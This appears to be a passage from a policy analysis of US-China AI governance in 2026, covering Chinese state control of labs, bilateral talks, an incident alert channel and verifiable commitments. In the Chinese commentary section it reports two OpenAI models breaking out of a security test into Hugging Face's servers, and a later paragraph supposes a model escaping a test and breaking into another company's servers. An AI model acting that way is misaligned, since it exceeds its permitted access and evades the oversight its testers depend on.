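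Their agreement on the problem doesn't prove that state control caused it. The speaker blames the economy, the business environment and the culture, and Yang describes a habit much older than the 2026 travel limits. But the speaker also says many Chinese teams go abroad because customers at home are less willing to pay for business software. If so, rules that make it harder to move a company abroad could cut such teams off from their best customers. Manus is hiring in Beijing again, which defenders of the rules can cite, but it is a company that already existed.

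The Party may accept some loss of initiative. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, an analysis in the European review Le Grand Continent, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Officials who think this way could consider a policy successful even if it slowed the laboratories. Closer control probably helps China keep its current AI capabilities but makes another company like DeepSeek less likely to emerge. This loss would be hard to see because it would consist of companies that were never founded.

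### What Chinese writers want and fear

Chinese commentary on the United States tends to combine criticism with offers of cooperation. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, uses as its example a July 2026 accident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for material about the test. Zhong blames an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and criticises Europe for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation. Zhong ends by opposing the overuse of "national security" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about export controls.

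China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) is more conciliatory. It calls the two countries' strengths highly complementary and argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. It appeared a week after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, so it probably reflects the diplomatic mood as well as its authors' opinions.

State security officials worry more about China's own politics. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI could threaten political stability and the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart, rather than AI agents killing everyone.

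Some influential people and publications in China do discuss AI's danger to humanity. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for caution to a People's Daily commentator, under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". In mid-November, Qiushi warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article didn't propose slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

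Chinese and American officials can therefore both call for "human control" of AI while worrying about different things. This needn't prevent an agreement, because both governments can want to stop a model from attacking a power grid even if one also worries about what its citizens read in the model's answers.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington valuable information about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

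On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks. That made agreement easier but ruled out trading chip access for safety measures. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, name mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles, but report that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

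Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. Caixin reported the channel as part of an eight-point outcome. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. The difference probably doesn't affect the channel, but it shows that the two sides had only loosely agreed on the wording.

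In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

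Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. The claim of a military pledge therefore rests on the American account. By contrast, both governments published the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

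Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit but spoke of "joint guardrails" after his meeting with Xi there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump wants arrangements with China alone. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten its chip restrictions, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the threats to the improved relationship. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session promised for November separately from the Shenzhen meeting.

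### Whom Beijing could bind, and what others could check

An agreement with China would have to cover more developers than one with the United States, where three companies lead. If each of 15 Chinese developers had a 98% chance of keeping to an agreed limit, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would comply would be about 74%, compared with 94% for three developers. But Chinese developers answer to the same government, so their number matters less than how much Beijing wants to enforce the limit.

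Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Chinese companies as working under "constraints and prods" from the state without being fully controlled by it. Officials can refuse to approve a public chatbot, summon a founder or stop engineers from leaving the country. No published Chinese rule limits what a laboratory trains for its own research. Officials could probably impose such a limit quickly through private instructions, but foreigners could not read them or know whether they were still in force.

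| Possible commitment | Whom Beijing would have to bind | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Any developer or user of a dangerous model | Only incidents that become visible abroad |
| Keep humans in charge of major military action | The PLA | Almost nothing |
| Test models before publishing their weights | About 15 developers of very large models, and some smaller ones | The published model, but not earlier versions |
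| Limit the largest training runs | Developers and data-centre operators | Some large sites, from their buildings and power supply |

A limit on training would be the hardest to verify. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies has a range three million H100-equivalents wide, more than a thousand times the size of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. The largest runs now need far more chips than V3 did, which makes them harder to hide. But export controls make checking more difficult in one respect, because a company that trains on smuggled chips won't admit to having them. Inspectors would need either access to data centres or a promise that what they found there would not be punished.

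Warnings about incidents need less trust, since the government giving one often benefits. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, Washington would want Beijing to know it was an accident, not an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from an American security institute, argues for regular talks before the first emergency. Officials who have already exchanged warnings about minor incidents are more likely to believe a warning about a serious one.

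Published weights limit what an agreement between the two governments can achieve, because neither can recall them. Once a model is on thousands of computers, a later ban stops only the people who choose to obey it, and users can train away some of the model's safeguards. The agreement also wouldn't bind a company in a third country that has a copy. Zhou reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. A foreign security official could see this result as a warning, since criminals can also download GLM-5.3.

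On the other hand, anyone with enough chips can test a published model, so open weights make it easier to check what Chinese developers have released. A rule would therefore work best just before publication. Both governments could require developers to test large open models for skill at cyber attacks and weapons design, and to withhold any that score too high. Beijing would need a new requirement, since its current reviews target public chatbots. It would also have to accept slower releases, which could drive away Chinese companies' foreign users. It would probably insist that Washington apply the same rule to American open models such as Muse Glimmer.
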